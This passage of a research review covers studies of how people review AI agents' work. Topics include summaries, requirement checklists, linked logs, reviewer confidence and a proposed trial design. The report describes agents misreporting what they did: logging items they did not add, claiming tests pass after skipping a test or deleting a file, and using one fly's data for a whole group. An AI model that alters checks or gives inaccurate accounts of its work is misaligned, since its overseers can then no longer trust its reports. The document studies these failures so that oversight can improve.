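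Few teams could run even a small trial after every change to a prompt. They can collect comments from users all the time, as BT-Nurse's developers did, and save decision trials for larger changes, such as a new summarizing model or a shorter must-report list. Incident investigators may need a different kind of test. Reiter thinks that interactive visual tools are probably better than text for people who spend weeks exploring a large data set. He notes that such tools are very hard to compare in controlled experiments because the work takes so long and analysts differ so much in skill.

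## Studies of people reviewing AI agents

In 2026 several research teams tested how well people catch an AI agent's mistakes. None of them seems to have compared generated summaries with both raw logs and human-written summaries. But they found that a clearer display can make reviewers faster and more confident without helping them find more errors, and generated summaries may carry the same risk.

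### Small errors in a long log

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser. The system displays a text log of every step, with short summaries in between and screenshots alongside.

The researchers first watched people run several tasks at once. One participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. A quick look at the cart in the browser would have revealed the mistake.

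Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants in those attempts noticed the estimate, and none of the three reached the right figure. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". The researchers had chosen tasks on which the agent sometimes failed, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

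### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

Next, the researchers manually created three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A requirements list turned the user's request into a checklist and added the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family wanted no guest tickets.

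Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each display.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements list | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 542 seconds |

Each display was tested on different tasks, so the requirements list may have been paired with errors that were easier to find. People also spent the longest on wrong answers when using the list, and they went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. This extra reading may explain part of the list's advantage.

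Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that displaying the overall process encourages this mistake, because it can hide errors in how the agent carried out a step. For the refund log, for example, "The agent ran the tests, edited the code, ran the tests again and reported the result" describes a sensible process but leaves out the skipped test and the deleted file.

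Removing the process also causes problems. Some participants caught errors by noticing that a step was missing, and others felt lost when the requirements list separated facts from the steps that produced them.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The final interface therefore linked the requirements list to the full log. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

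An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, people who caught an error took 41 seconds less on average with the new interface. Individual times varied by about 62 seconds, so the effect size is −0.65 after a correction for small samples. The last column gives the range of effect sizes that fits the data reasonably well.

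| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

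The small gain in accuracy, from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48, came only from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. With the new interface, they were slightly more confident about the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) than about the right ones (4.71).

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that green check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. They filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly reported it as met. For example, "test_refund passes" could get a check mark because the agent reported that all tests pass. A checklist based on external evidence such as test output might do better, but the researchers didn't test one.

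Twelve people are enough to discover that a problem exists. If one reviewer in five tends to make a certain mistake, a group of twelve has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. But a group of twelve is too small to measure how common the mistake is, and it can reveal only very large differences between interfaces. With 24 wrong answers per interface, the study could reliably have detected a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to about 85%, but not a rise to 65%. The evidence that reviewers found errors faster is also weak, because the interval for the difference includes zero. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

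The agent ran on GPT-4o and later GPT-5, which are old now. Current agents make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

### Car engineers with log summaries

*From Logs to Lessons* (Ekström, Rhedin Stam et al., 2026) directly tested generated summaries of logs, although the logs came from car software, not AI agents. Eight engineers at Volvo Cars diagnosed five real test failures, with logs of up to 727 megabytes. For each failure, one engineer had the logs and summaries written by GPT-4o, and another had only the logs. Two of the engineers worked on two failures each, once with summaries and once without.

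After each session, the engineers rated their workload on scales from 0 to 100.

| Median rating | With summaries | Logs only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 63.0 | 58.5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
| Effort | 65 | 30 |
| Frustration | 20 | 30 |

With five sessions in each condition, a single engineer could shift these medians a lot, and Ekström and colleagues did not test them for significance. Still, summaries could plausibly add work, because the engineers had to read and assess each one and then usually went through the log anyway. The summaries also contained a lot of irrelevant detail because the researchers had not filtered the logs first, which engineers normally do. Engineers who asked for new summaries of filtered logs found them more useful.

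Most participants read the summary at the start and never returned to it. One called the tool "a win-win" because a poor summary would only mean doing the usual work. That seems too optimistic, since a poor summary can also lead a reader to stop looking. Another engineer noticed that a summary described normal behaviour as a fault, and thought someone with less experience might have believed it. The study reports workload and opinions but not how often the summaries led to a correct diagnosis.

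### Explaining a known failure is easier than noticing one

Two other studies had much better results. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), people tried to find out why a coding agent had failed. Technical readers identified the cause in 42% of cases from the raw log, 68% when they also had a language model's explanation, and 89% with a structured report that included a diagram and recommendations. For non-technical readers, the figures were 18%, 52% and 76%. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about coding agents' logs in an average of 44 seconds with a visual display and 100 seconds with the ordinary log.

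In both studies, the researchers told people what to look for. Every run in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* was a failure, and each question in *From Watching to Steering* directed people to part of a run. An incident investigator is in a similar position and may benefit just as much from a summary. A user deciding whether to accept an agent's work doesn't know whether anything went wrong, so these results probably overstate how much a summary would help that user.

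A trial from October 2026 shows that errors are hard to notice without such a hint. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite containing a defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects that the checks missed. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

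In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would probably not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases across the study, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it.

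A summary could help here by describing what a passing test covers and which requirements nobody has tested. These participants would have known where to look if they had read, "All supplied checks passed, but none of them included a refund."

### Involving people earlier

Better summaries may be less useful than involving people while the agent works. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of overseeing an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based methods, but people did not improve as much at stepping in once such an action was visible.

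*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, by Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, describes a spreadsheet agent they built that lets users inspect and change each step. They tested it with 16 people and report that users found errors that a review afterwards would have missed. They conclude that oversight requires users to take part in decisions as the agent makes them.

This makes sense for work that the user wants to shape. But many people use agents so that they can do something else in the meantime, as participants told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. These users will still need to review finished runs.

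### A decision trial for agent summaries

A proper test of agent summaries could keep the rotating design and decision score of the BT-45 trial. The following version is a proposal:

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Runs | Real agent logs, half with faults that experts have confirmed and half clean |
| Formats | Generated summary, human-written summary, raw log with a search tool |
| Order | Every reviewer uses all three formats on different runs, and the order and pairing rotate between reviewers |
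| Decisions | Accept, send back or investigate a specific problem, scored against the experts' answers |
| Time | From opening the run to the final decision, including time spent in the log |
| Confidence | A rating from 1 to 7 after each decision, averaged separately for right and wrong decisions |

The human-written summaries show how much any short text can help reviewers. If reviewers miss the same faults with these summaries as with the generated ones, a better language model probably won't solve the problem. All reviewers should be able to open the log, because they could do so at work.

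Reviewers given the raw log need a realistic time limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. The log contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A reviewer with unlimited time might do very well with such a log, but nobody would have that much time for every run. A limit of ten minutes would be closer to real conditions.

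The clean runs guard against reviewers who reject everything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is a precedent for including them, since each participant dealt with 11 actions that the task required and 7 that went too far.

Even so, faults would be far more common in the trial than at work, and reviewers would soon become suspicious. In the programming trial, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second. One said the first round had made them suspect "a trap". The trial can still compare formats, but it would probably overstate how many faults reviewers catch in daily work.

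The runs should also vary in length, because a way of summarizing that works for a twelve-event log may fail for one with a thousand events. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to review.

### How many judgments the trial needs

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of faults with the raw log, and a developer wants to know whether summaries raise this to 65%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of judgments of faulty runs needed in each format is about

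n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15² ≈ 167

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference, as in the earlier formula for decision scores. Clean runs don't count towards the 167, because they measure false alarms.

If each reviewer judged four faulty runs in each format, 42 reviewers would provide enough judgments. But the formula assumes that the judgments are independent, and a careful person will tend to do well on all four. One common correction multiplies n by

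1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is how strongly they are correlated. With m = 4 and a guess of 0.1 for ρ, the trial needs 217 judgments per format, or about 55 reviewers. Because each person uses every format, some of the differences between people cancel out, so the true number may be lower.

Adding four clean runs per format brings the total to 24 runs per reviewer. At a maximum of ten minutes per run, the trial would take up to four hours per reviewer and 220 hours overall.

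The choice of runs matters as much as the number of reviewers. Participants in the programming trial fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task. A trial that used the same four faulty runs for everyone would mostly measure how hard those four were. A better trial would use several dozen faulty runs and give each reviewer a different selection.

### Whether summaries encourage rubber-stamping

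Reviewers who receive a clear, fluent summary may approve the work without checking anything. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured a rise in confidence that supports this worry. More reliable agents could make the problem worse because, as Passi and Singh point out, people become complacent when things usually go well.

Alertness may also fade quickly. In the programming trial, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people did the tasks in the second order, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how reviewers tire as they handle more requests for approval, but its results come from a simulation, and it proposes a study with real reviewers as the next step.

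However, people also approve work too easily without summaries. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped or gave up on the reasoning an agent displayed because there was too much of it. Participants in the programming trial had no log summaries either, and they were usually confident when they missed defects.

Links to evidence are the most obvious safeguard, and they seem to get readers to consult the log. All twelve participants in the study of the linked interface used the text log at some point, compared with half in the study of the three shorter displays. But they caught no more wrong answers with the linked interface than with the ordinary log. Links also don't show what a summary has left out, so they need to be combined with a must-report list.

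Random audits of raw logs can find problems that don't show up in the result or the summary. Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's data to represent the whole group, but its figures were within the accepted range because that fly happened to be close to the average. The researchers discovered this only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

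Audits also give reviewers feedback on what they missed. After feedback in the programming trial, people caught more defects, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.17 before and 4.09 after. A company should therefore judge its reviewers by audit results rather than by their confidence.

Reviewers can also make a prediction before they read the summary. For the refund task, a reviewer might write, "Only refund.py should change. The agent might alter the test instead of fixing the code." The skipped test and the deleted file would then stand out. This resembles cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think about a problem before or while they receive a computer's advice. It might help with a common weakness in the programming trial. In 29 of 71 cases, participants ran only a generic check or no check beyond the compulsory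 one.

Writing a prediction takes perhaps a minute. That would be almost 17 hours a week for 1,000 weekly runs, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be serious or irreversible. None of these studies tested predictions with agent summaries, but the proposed trial could ask a random half of the reviewers to write one before each run. If predictions help, those reviewers should catch more faults and be less confident when they miss one.
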